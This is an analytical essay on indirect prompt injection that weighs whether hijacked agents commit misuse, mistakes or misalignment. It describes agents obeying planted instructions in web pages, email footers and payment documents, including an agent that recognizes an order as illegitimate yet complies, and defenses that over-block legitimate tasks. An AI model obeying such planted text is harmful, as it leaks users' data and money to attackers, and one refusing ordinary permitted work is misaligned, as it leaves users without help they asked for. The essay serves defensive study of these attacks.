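# AI Agents That Follow Planted Instructions: Misuse, Mistake or Misalignment?

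## How planted instructions reach an agent, and why the label is disputed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions on a user's behalf, such as browsing the web, sending email or running code. To do this, it has to read material the user did not write, including web pages, shared files, incoming mail and the output of other programs. Anyone who can write to one of those places can leave text there to direct the agent's actions. If that person has no authority over the agent, the text is a planted instruction. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection, or injection for short, and an agent that has acted on a planted instruction is a hijacked agent.

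Suppose a hijacked agent sends the user's passwords to a stranger. This looks like misuse, because a malicious human caused it. It also looks like misalignment, because the model did something its developer had tried to train out of it. Or perhaps it was a mistake, and the planted text fooled the model. The label affects where people look for a fix. For instance, screening users for bad intentions would not help here, because the user is innocent.

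### One stream of text

Most agents run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, which Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, set out in detail. For a user who wants a summary of a web page, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer of the application writes a system prompt, which describes the agent's job and the tools it may use.
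2. The user types the request.
3. The application joins the two into a single sequence of text, with markers that show where each part begins and what kind of source it came from, and passes the sequence to the model.
4. The model writes a continuation. This may include some reasoning about what to do, and it ends in a tool call: the name of a tool (here a browser) and the details the tool needs (here the page's address).
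5. Ordinary software runs the tool. The application adds the result, in this case the text of the page, to the end of the sequence under a marker for tool output.
6. The model processes the sequence again, now longer, and writes the next continuation. That may be another tool call or the finished summary.

A planted instruction enters at step 5. The attacker controls some of the words that arrive there, but not the marker above them, which the application sets. But the marker is just another part of the sequence. Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing in the model's architecture separates the system prompt from the user's request or from a stranger's web page. The same machinery processes all of it, and developers have trained that machinery to follow instructions.

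In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system mixes trusted instructions with untrusted data and an attacker supplies data that contains instructions.

Getting the text in front of an agent takes little skill. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists several routes. An attacker can publish a page and push it up the search rankings, put the instruction in a code repository that programmers import from, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. The victim doesn't have to see anything. In a test of the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, text on a page that was invisible to the user still reached the model and changed its behavior.

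### The intended order of authority

Developers try to make models respect the markers. Each marker assigns a role (system, user, tool output, or the model's own reasoning), which is meant to show both where a piece of text came from and how much authority it has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended meanings. User text comes from outside and needs a response. The model's reasoning is its own work, which it should trust and act on. Tool output is outside content that the model should use without following any instructions in it.

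OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, gives the fullest public ranking of instructions. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the application developer's instructions and the user's. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages; elsewhere a system prompt usually comes from the developer.) Default guidelines, which context alone can override, rank below the user's instructions. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority. A model should treat any instruction it finds in them as information about what the text contains.

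Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) arrives at much the same rule by naming three "principals" whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its model Claude, and users. It classes search results, documents and tool results as "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to follow its principals' guidance.

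So a hijacked agent has usually departed from what its developer has publicly said it wants. But these documents describe intentions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec a target and concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it.

Tool output has no authority by default, but a user can give it some. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file, and someone who says "follow the steps on this page" gives the page authority explicitly. OpenAI therefore asks the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow low-risk instructions the user clearly intended, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise, the model should act on its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. This approach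 is sensible, and probably unavoidable if agents are to be useful, but it complicates the labels because an agent cannot tell from the role marker alone which instructions are legitimate.

Someone may be allowed to write text that an agent reads without being allowed to direct the agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* A seller, entitled to publish text about its own product, added generic directions telling shopping and planning assistants to favor the product, connect it to whatever they knew about the user, and offer follow-up help with it. The seller never saw the user's data. The assistant, running on GPT-5, stayed within its ordinary permissions and left the final choice to the user. Simulated users approved the seller's product more often than when the text was neutral, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the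 environment. These users were language models, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown. But the experiment does show that a planted instruction need not ask for anything as obviously wrong as stealing a password.

### Injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022 the researcher Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a text to translate that contained an order to print a taunt instead. The model printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" (Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*), after SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a command of their own can get it executed. Programmers solved this by sending the command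 and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

Those early examples were direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application and tries to override the developer's instructions. Willison describes a recruitment startup whose Twitter bot replied automatically to posts about remote work, until people found that they could make it say almost anything. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker is someone else. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems through content that the model retrieved.

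Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user looks for wording that gets around the model's safety training to obtain forbidden material, such as instructions for making a drug. People constantly confuse it with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained. Willison also said that the US standards agency NIST misclassified jailbreaking by listing it under direct injection in its January 2024 taxonomy of attacks. Ye and colleagues take a middle position and count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's text impersonates something with more authority, such as a system prompt.

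The choice between misuse, mistake and misalignment depends most on whether the user is the attacker. The user is the attacker in jailbreaking and direct injection, but in indirect injection the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have used the application.

### Counting hijacks

Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A common test bed is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and team chat. Each trial pairs a harmless user task with a malicious one hidden in the data. After the run, a program checks the simulated workplace to see, for example, whether the email the attacker wanted was sent. An agent that only talks about sending it does not count as hijacked.

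The success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, so a low rate on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of safety. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) then developed new attacks against that model, and the best of these reached 81% on tasks they had not practiced on. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The choice of model matters as much. Hofer and colleagues' automated method, which rewrites an attack until it works, succeeded in about 45% of attempts against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, but only about 5% against GPT-5.

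The rate also leaves out what the agent believed about who gave the order, which the labels depend on. Because the rate counts only actions, an agent that mistook the planted order for the user's own adds as much to the score as one that had worked out that the order came from an intruder and followed it anyway.

### Three labels and four cases

The labels come from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Misuse is harm that a user intentionally causes with the AI system, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to harm.

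Misuse, misalignment and mistake all fit a hijacked agent poorly. Someone other than the user certainly intended the harm, so misuse fits only if "user" includes anyone whose words steer the model. Misalignment requires that the agent knew, and it is often unclear whether it did. "Mistake" fits an agent that did not know, but it seems an odd word for an outcome that an adversary designed.

The companies also don't share a vocabulary. OpenAI classes malicious instructions hidden in a website as "misaligned goals", along with cases where the model misunderstands its task, such as deleting every file when the user asked it to clean up the desktop. The model doesn't need to know that anything is wrong for a case to fit that heading. OpenAI's separate category for harmful instructions covers only those from users and developers, so it excludes planted instructions.

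Much of the disagreement comes from treating hijacking as one thing. Four cases pull it apart:

- *The crude case.* The user asks for a summary of a page, and text on the page tells the agent to send a password file to a stranger. The agent sends it.
- *The disguised case.* The page carries the same order, but the attacker has written it to sound like the user, and the agent takes it as the user's.
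- *The recognized case.* The agent states in its reasoning that the text is not from the user, and complies anyway.
- *The undetectable case.* The user tells the agent to pay suppliers as a shared document directs. An intruder has added a line directing payment to a new account, and the agent pays it.

The crude and disguised cases are modeled on a test by Ye and colleagues, in which an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarize a web page. The planted instruction and the damage are the same in both cases, and only the wording differs. Why wording affects a model so strongly, even when the correct role marker is in front of it, is a question about the model's internal states. In the recognized case, the agent has apparently identified the source correctly, which makes the label "mistake" much harder to defend.

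The undetectable case differs from the others because the user did give the document authority over the payments. OpenAI discusses a similar case in which a user tells the assistant to apply the security updates on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask, which is reasonable to expect because no normal IT department would request those changes. A new account number is not suspicious in the same way, since suppliers do change banks. In explaining why it writes explicit policies, OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction. The assistant may not be able to observe who typed the extra line into the payment document.

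## What the definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistake imply

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misuse, misalignment and mistakes in order to plan for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. But it says the same categories apply to harm from AI in general, so it is fair to apply them to smaller harms.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to find the newest email from a travel coordinator and add the flight's arrival time to a project note. The email includes the time, but its footer contains an instruction to drop the request and forward the note to an outside address. The agent copies the address, prepares an email containing the note, and never adds the arrival time.

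The DeepMind researchers name what drives the risk for each label. In misuse the user is an adversary, in misalignment the AI is an adversary, and mistakes happen because the real world is complex. In the travel-note case, the adversary is the stranger who wrote the footer, not the user or the AI.

The researchers' fourth category, structural risk, covers harm that arises from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented. The footer case doesn't fit this category either, because the stranger could have left the footer out. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, a review of the DeepMind paper, would call it structural whenever another AI makes yours go wrong. Under DeepMind's definition, though, a footer written by an AI would still not count as structural if changing that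 one AI would have prevented the harm.

### Misuse and the meaning of "user"

The full definition of misuse covers users who modify or deploy an AI system to do harm, as well as those who ask it for something harmful. The travel-note case falls outside this definition if "user" has its ordinary meaning, because the user wanted an arrival time and the stranger who wanted the note never opened the application. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by the intentions of whoever runs the agent, and it counts injection as unintentional harm for much the same reason.

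The DeepMind researchers then call their definition similar to the one in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which considered only scenarios in which someone "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to undermine the security of others. The word "compromises" can include hijacking, because a person can compromise a system that somebody else is using. Among the new threats they expected, Brundage and colleagues listed attackers who exploit weaknesses in AI systems that defenders have deployed, for example through data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model err). A planted instruction fits the description of an adversarial example quite well.

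So the two definitions differ on hijacked agents. The DeepMind researchers also vary their own wording. Their opening summary describes misuse as a human deliberately using the system to cause harm, without requiring that the human be the user. They discuss prompt injection alongside jailbreaks in their chapter on misuse, but there they have in mind someone telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions. The defense they describe trains the model to rank the system prompt above the user's input, which would do nothing about instructions planted in an email footer. The chapter on misalignment later covers outsiders who take over a system by injection, in a passage on computer security.

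This would be misuse if "user" were defined loosely enough to include the stranger. But the label would describe only what the stranger did, and the stranger needed the agent's cooperation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues, about hypothetical AI systems that surpass humans at nearly everything, that misuse seems to require an AI that is aligned to some degree, because people cannot carry out plans with a system they cannot control. The stranger in the travel-note case gets this kind of obedience from an agent that owes it to someone else, and calling the case misuse does not explain why the agent obeyed.

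### Mistakes when there is an adversary

DeepMind's full definition of a mistake requires that the AI system was unaware of the harm, that the user neither asked for nor intended it, and that the sequence of outputs was short. The last condition separates mistakes from slow structural problems. The travel-note case clearly meets the conditions about the user and the length, but whether the AI system was unaware of the harm depends on the agent.

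The researchers' present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. They also imagine an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and a medical system that has access only to digital records when staff have shared key facts by word of mouth. They attribute such errors to a lack of capabilities or information.

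The glue case resembles a hijacking. In both, a model takes text at face value though it has no reason to trust the writer. But whoever joked about glue was not trying to control an AI system.

The researchers set mistakes aside as a low priority, but their argument relies on there being no adversary. Without one, they reason, standard safety engineering such as testing can cut the risk drastically, as it has for human error. Where adversaries are a concern, they expect people to have already built defenses against them, which should also be enough to stop accidents. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion on the same condition, writing that "without an intelligent adversary" people and AI can work on mistakes like any other problem.

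Without the condition, the reasoning fails. If an agent misreads one web page in 100,000 as an order from its user, it will do so about ten times over a million ordinary pages, and few of those ten pages will contain a harmful order. A test on ordinary pages would make the agent look very safe. But an attacker who discovers what triggers the misreading can put it on every page they control, together with an order of their choice. The error rate on ordinary pages is therefore almost useless for predicting the error rate on the attacker's pages. CAISI's red-teamers demonstrated something similar with the attacks they wrote for one model.

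Much of what the researchers propose against misuse is aimed at the user: vetting customers, monitoring their requests, and training the model to refuse harmful ones. Someone who asks for a flight's arrival time would not trigger any of these measures, so the point about existing defenses does not make the argument sound.

DeepMind's definition of a mistake does not exclude cases involving an adversary, so a hijacked agent can have made a mistake in DeepMind's sense. But the argument for giving mistakes a low priority depends on there being no adversary, so calling the hijacked agent's action a mistake is no reason to expect routine testing to fix the problem.

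### What "knowingly" covers

The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly". The DeepMind researchers deliberately apply it to the process that trained the AI system as well as to the system itself, whereas in everyday speech it would mean only that the system was aware of what it was doing.

The researchers call a system's behavior misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the system's surroundings. In the researchers' example, an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The joke is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact that the AI never received.

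A model may be unable to put an intrinsic reason into words. Under DeepMind's criterion, a factor still counts if someone could train a probe to predict it from the model's internal activations, even if nobody has done so. Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and a probe is a simple classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, gives the usual linear form of a probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, W and b are numbers learned from labeled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ, such as "this text is an instruction".

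This covers a lot. In a footnote, the paper includes "instinctive" biases and cases where training has taught a model to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Elsewhere, it counts rules of thumb that training has built into a system as part of what the system knows, and compares them to a person's unconscious biases.

Two of their examples show that a system can be misaligned without realizing that it is doing anything wrong. In one, a system that helps decide on loans rejects applicants from minority groups too often, because part of the model adjusts its evaluation according to the applicant's group. The other is sycophancy. During training, human raters tended to reward answers that matched their own views, so the model learned to infer the user's view and let it sway its verdict. In the study they cite, the model's evaluation of an argument agreed with the user's view 80%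 of the time.

### The broad reading

Apply the same treatment to a hijacked agent. If nearly all the instructions in training come from people entitled to give them, a model can do equally well by learning "follow instructions from people with authority" or by learning "follow instructions wherever they appear". The DeepMind researchers have a name for what happens if it learns the wrong one. They call it goal misgeneralization: the system acquires an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces bad results in new situations. For them it is one of the two sources of misalignment. (The other, specification gaming, occurs when the training itself rewards the wrong thing.)

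An agent that has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear will obey the email footer. It acts because the text contains a command, which a probe could presumably detect. Its designers would not endorse that as a reason for forwarding someone's travel note. The agent therefore caused harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers reject, which makes it misaligned even if the model did not represent the footer as coming from a stranger.

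On this broad reading, almost every hijacking is misalignment. The exception is a case like the payment document, where the agent followed the intruder's line because the user had given the document authority, a reason the designers endorse. The harm depended on who typed the line, and the agent didn't have that information, just as the AI in the funeral example didn't know where the user was.

DeepMind's researchers offer another test that gives the same result. They regard misalignment as a property of the model, so someone can find it by examining only the model and a given input. Identifying misuse or a mistake also requires looking at the wider setting. Someone who examined the travel-note agent and the text it received could find the fault, because the marker above the footer identified it as tool output. The same examination of the payment agent would find nothing wrong.

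The broad reading has good support in the text. According to the footnote on "knowingly", the short definition is a simplification, and the precise version is in the account of intrinsic reasons. It is also hard to see why a trained tendency to agree with users should count as misalignment if a trained tendency to obey footers does not.

It is odd to say that the agent "knew". A proposal about legal liability suggests that it is more natural to attribute the knowledge to the developer. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that courts should use what an AI system was capable of predicting to establish "constructive knowledge" on the part of its developer, so that the developer cannot call the outcome unforeseeable. It would also treat developers as knowing the risks that their training data reflects. As in the broad reading, what is in the system and its training determines what counts as known.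 On this view, the developer should have prepared the agent for a stranger's instructions in the inbox, even if the agent was not aware of them.

### The narrow reading

On a narrower reading, an agent knowingly causes harm only if it recognized that the instruction was illegitimate and followed it anyway. A tendency to obey commands explains why an agent was easy to fool, but an agent can have that tendency without knowing that a particular command is improper.

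The text supports this reading too. In their overview chart, the researchers describe misalignment as an AI taking actions that it knows the developer didn't intend, and they list an adversarial AI as the driver. An agent that mistakes a stranger's order for the user's is not acting as an adversary. The researchers explain in another footnote that "knowingly" restricts misalignment to a subset of what others have discussed under alignment. If every trained tendency counted as knowledge, the restriction would exclude very little. They also write, in their passage on security, that outsiders can use injection to compromise an AI system that is not misaligned. On the broad reading, that could happen only in rare cases like the payment document.

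The glue-on-pizza case is the best evidence for the narrow reading. The researchers class it as a mistake, even though taking sarcasm at face value is also a trained tendency that designers would not endorse. A defender of the broad reading could reply that the model had no internal sign of the sarcasm for a probe to find. But the argument about the email footer relied only on the factor that drove the output, not on any sign of the stranger. For the pizza, that factor might be "this page offers a cooking tip", which a probe could surely detect. Applied consistently, the broad reading makes the glue case misalignment and leaves missing information as the only source of mistakes, but the researchers explicitly list lack of capabilities as a source too.

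Alignment is more commonly understood in terms of what a system is trying to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. An agent fooled by a disguised order is arguably trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is. This description fits less well if the agent doesn't track who wants what and simply acts on the latest command.

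The broad reading requires only that the agent "knows" the factor that produced its output, while the narrow reading requires it to know that the output is unwanted. The DeepMind researchers use both, in passages that cannot be reconciled. They use the broad reading to define misalignment. They use the narrow reading when they define a mistake as a case where the AI did not know that its outputs would lead to unintended harm, but then they tell readers to interpret "know" through intrinsic reasons.

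### Signs that the model does not use

The probe criterion is a problem for the narrow reading. Suppose an agent forwards the note without comment, but a probe can read from its activations that the footer is illegitimate. It is unclear whether the agent recognized the instruction.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions, it does not show that the model depends on that information when it decides what to do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could accurately read the count from the parts of the activations that corresponded to objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts did influence the answer, even though probes could read the count from them only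 weakly. In their chapter on interpretability, DeepMind's researchers class probing as a purely correlational technique that doesn't give much confidence in its conclusions.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that a probe trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may be detecting typical attack wording, in which case its accuracy is not evidence that the model recognizes the attack.

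A sign that the footer is illegitimate is not the reason the agent obeyed it and, if anything, is a reason the agent should have refused. DeepMind's criterion, taken literally, is whether a probe could read the factor that *caused* the harmful output, so a probe for illegitimacy does not show whether the criterion is met. Such a probe bears more directly on whether the agent knew that something was wrong, but its evidence there is incomplete. An unused sign suggests that the agent had what it needed to recognize the instruction as illegitimate. Showing that it did so requires further evidence, such as a statement in its written reasoning or an experiment showing that the sign affects what it does.

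### Three grades of knowledge

Hijacked agents can then be sorted into three grades:

- *Recognized.* The agent registered the instruction as illegitimate and followed it anyway.
- *Missed.* The agent could have recognized the instruction from what it had in front of it, but did not.
- *Undetectable.* Nothing the agent received separated the planted instruction from a legitimate one.

"Could have" here refers to the information the agent had, so a model too weak to use a correct role marker still belongs under "missed", although one might want to judge it less harshly.

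An agent belongs under "recognized" only if it registered that it was not supposed to comply with the instruction. Noticing where the instruction came from is not enough. For example, an agent might see that a seller wrote some advice and follow it because it believes the user would be happy with that. It has identified the source correctly but has not knowingly gone against anyone.

| Grade | Example | Label for the agent, narrow reading | Label for the agent, broad reading |
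|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | The agent writes that the order is not from the user and that it should not follow it, then complies | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Missed | A disguised order arrives under a correct tool-output marker, and the agent takes it as the user's | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Undetectable | An intruder adds a line to a payment document that the user told the agent to follow | Mistake | Mistake |

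The readings differ only over missed instructions, but these are not rare. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes two main patterns among failures where a probe detects the injection: either the agent's written reasoning never mentions the danger, or it mentions the danger but this doesn't constrain the action. These patterns correspond roughly to missed and recognized instructions. The travel-note agent's actions fit either pattern, so they aren't enough to determine its grade.

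*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the legal concepts of recklessness and negligence to companies that rely on AI systems. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence, a lesser standard, is a failure to take due care. An agent that missed a planted instruction did not consciously disregard anything, so negligence is the closer comparison. But negligence requires a duty of care, which is easier to attribute to a company than to a model. The paper's examples of recklessness include running a system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. If a company saw attackers hijack its agent in most of its own tests and still gave the agent access to customers' email, it would come close to this example, whether or not the agent recognized the planted instructions.

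The broad reading is probably the better account of what the DeepMind researchers wrote, because it follows the definition they call precise. But it is less useful for sorting hijacked agents, because it gives the same label to an agent fooled by a clever disguise and an agent that noted the intrusion and went along with it, although the second is much more worrying. The narrow reading gives them different labels, but it depends on facts about the agent's internal states that are hard to establish. The broad reading usually requires only the text the agent received and what it did.

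In his review, by contrast, Mowshowitz objects to tying misalignment closely to "intrinsic reasons" and would look instead at the outputs and results a system produces. He doesn't discuss hijacked agents there, but a standard based purely on results would seem to make even the payment agent misaligned, since the money went somewhere that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Calling an agent misaligned would then give no indication of what it could have done differently.

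### Using two labels at once

The DeepMind researchers describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so a case can fall into more than one. In their example, which combines misuse and misalignment, a malicious person helps a misaligned AI smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For such cases, they recommend starting with the remedies for each part.

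Hijacking seems to be an obvious case of both misuse by the attacker and a mistake or misalignment by the agent. Classifying it as both has the advantage of recording that the attacker did something wrong without implying that the agent worked as it should.

The definitions allow a case to be both misuse and misalignment, but their wording keeps it from being both misuse and a mistake, because a mistake requires that the user did not ask for the harm. If "user" means the person the agent works for, the travel-note case can be a mistake but is not misuse. If "user" also includes the stranger, the case is misuse but can't be a mistake, because a user did ask for the harm. The case can be both only if "user" means something different in each definition, or if one relies on the shorter definition of a mistake in the researchers' opening summary, which does not mention the user.

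That is easy to fix. One could define misuse as harm that anyone intentionally causes through an AI system, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, and drop the condition about the user from the definition of a mistake. The payment document would then involve both misuse by the intruder and a mistake by the agent. If the agent had recognized that the instruction was planted, the labels would be misuse and misalignment. The double label settles these cases because the broad and narrow readings agree about the agent.

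When an agent fails to recognize that an instruction was planted, a double label settles only how to classify the attacker's part. Every hijacking has an attacker, so every double label will include "misuse", and the word can't distinguish one hijacked agent from another. We still have to decide whether the agent's part was a mistake or misalignment, which was the original difficulty. DeepMind's own example of a mixture avoids this problem because the AI and the person helping it both have bad intentions, whereas in a hijacking the attacker may be the only one who does.

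The areas are not exhaustive, so one could also add another for harm in which the adversary is an outsider. Mowshowitz, who calls the scheme "kind of a taxonomy of fault", thinks the bigger risk is defining its areas too narrowly. A separate area would avoid stretching the word "user", but it would describe the attack and not the agent. It would include both an agent that wrote down that an order came from an intruder and then obeyed it, and an agent that had no way of finding out.

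## Planted instructions that an agent cannot tell from legitimate ones

An agent needs to act on what it reads in tool outputs to do much of its work, so it can't avoid being hijacked by ignoring every instruction it finds there. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. A user who asks an agent to change a password wants it to fetch that code and enter it, even though the instruction comes from the page.

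*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most instructions in third-party content are helpful, such as a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first. Only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds while working, so a defense that ignores every outside instruction appears to barely reduce task completion there. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that each require the agent to follow at least one helpful outside instruction. Without an attack, an undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of them. It completed none with ProtectAI, a filter that screens tool outputs for text resembling an injection, and 10% with PIGuard, another filter.

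Training a model to resist injection can do similar damage. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained this way sometimes stopped at the emailed code and asked the user for it, even though they had been told to finish the task without involving the user. One training method cut the completion rate of Google's Gemma model on Li and colleagues' tasks from 62% to 46%, again with no attack under way. Dhouib and colleagues' own method, which includes examples of legitimate guidance in tool outputs, kept the completion rate at 60% and still reduced the attack success rate from 53% to under 2%. Much of the damage is therefore avoidable, at least when defending against fixed attacks that aren't adapted to the model.

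"Ignore all instructions in data" is hard to replace with a better rule that looks only at the text. An agent can't identify hostile text by checking whether the text changed its behavior, because legitimate evidence changes its behavior too (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Checking whether text is relevant to the task helps against crude attacks, but *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes these from on-topic injections, which a defense must separate from the task's legitimate content. Li and colleagues note that the same sentence can be trustworthy in a site's official interface and malicious in a user review. An agent therefore has to judge the sentence by who wrote it and what authority they had.

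### Defining an injection by authority

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build authority into the definition of an injection. They judge each action against an execution context, which consists of the user's request, the agent's actions and observations so far, its memory, the state of its environment, the sources that the system has authenticated, and a map of which sources may access which others. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

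- *Task alignment:* the user's objective is permissible, and the agent is still pursuing it.
- *Action alignment:* this particular action serves that objective.
- *Source authorization:* the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, with an exception for outside content that serves the task.
- *Data isolation:* information goes only where the permissions allow.

An indirect prompt injection occurs at step *t* when an input that acted as an instruction has a source *s* such that

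*s* ∉ S_auth,t and H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 0.

The first part means that *s* is not among the sources authenticated at that moment. In the second part, H_a returns 1 if the action a_t serves the user's objective o₀, given the history Tr_{t−1}, and 0 otherwise. Both parts must hold for something to count as an injection. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated website, but baking serves the task, so it is not an injection. An email that tells a summarizing agent to send out all the customer data satisfies both parts.

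This is a clear improvement on calling every instruction in data an attack. But Siu and colleagues describe H_a and the functions that trace an action back to its source as oracles. These oracles specify what a defender would need to know, but nobody can reliably compute them.

Siu and colleagues' formula for a secure action also conflicts with one of their own examples. A user asks the cooking agent to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. Siu and colleagues call following that instruction a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, even though the purchase serves the task. But their formula allows an agent to follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would classify the purchase as secure.

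The supplier payment from the undetectable case raises the same difficulty. H_a depends on the action, the history and the objective, which are identical whether the supplier or an intruder provided the new account number, so H_a must give the same answer both times. If it returns 1, the theft goes undetected, and if it returns 0, the definition wrongly flags an ordinary payment. A perfect record of who wrote the line would distinguish the two cases, but the formula does not use that record once the action counts as serving the task.

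### Two situations that look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) centers on this kind of ambiguity. It starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a laboratory follows those norms when it sends a patient's test result to the patient's doctor, but not when it sends the result to the patient's employer. The theory describes a flow with five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions that permit the flow, such as consent.

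Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to taking actions. An agent has to work out the five parameters of a request and then judge whether the action is legitimate. An attacker can falsify the parameters by forging a message from the user, which gives a false sender, or by inventing a company policy, which gives a false transmission principle. The attacker can also leave the parameters alone and influence the agent's judgment, for example by claiming that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

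Each of these claims might also be true. Suppose someone emails to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that always believes such emails will pay fraudsters, but one that never does will hold up genuine refunds.

Formally, suppose an action is appropriate in state w⁺ but inappropriate in state w⁻, where an attacker has imitated w⁺. Let O(w) be all the information the agent has in state w, including its memory and the results of any checks. If O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the agent must take the action with the same probability *p* in both states. It then carries out the attack in w⁻ with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request in w⁺ with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. An agent that doesn't randomize has *p* equal to 0 or 1, so it gets one of the two states wrong every time.

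The proof is trivial if the two observations are identical, so the argument depends on how often that happens. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that they do not prove such a pair exists in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. The theorem also takes as given which actions are appropriate. In their abstract, they go further and suggest that an adversary can "always" construct a context in which a blocked action looks legitimate. Their reason is that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about future agents that the theorem does not establish.

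The theorem also does not imply that the two errors are equally common or equally bad. If one in 10,000 new account numbers is fraudulent, an agent that pays them all will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the payments.

The theorem suggests a useful test. Anyone who claims a planted instruction was undetectable should be able to describe a legitimate situation that would have looked exactly the same to the agent. For the payment document, that situation is a supplier changing banks. But no honest page would tell a summarizing agent to send a password file to a stranger, so the claim fails in that case.

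### Experiments with plausible requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how agents handle requests that sound reasonable. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the sender claimed that somebody had already authorized the recipient's assistant to reply, and in the other the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, which were given only the emails, could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

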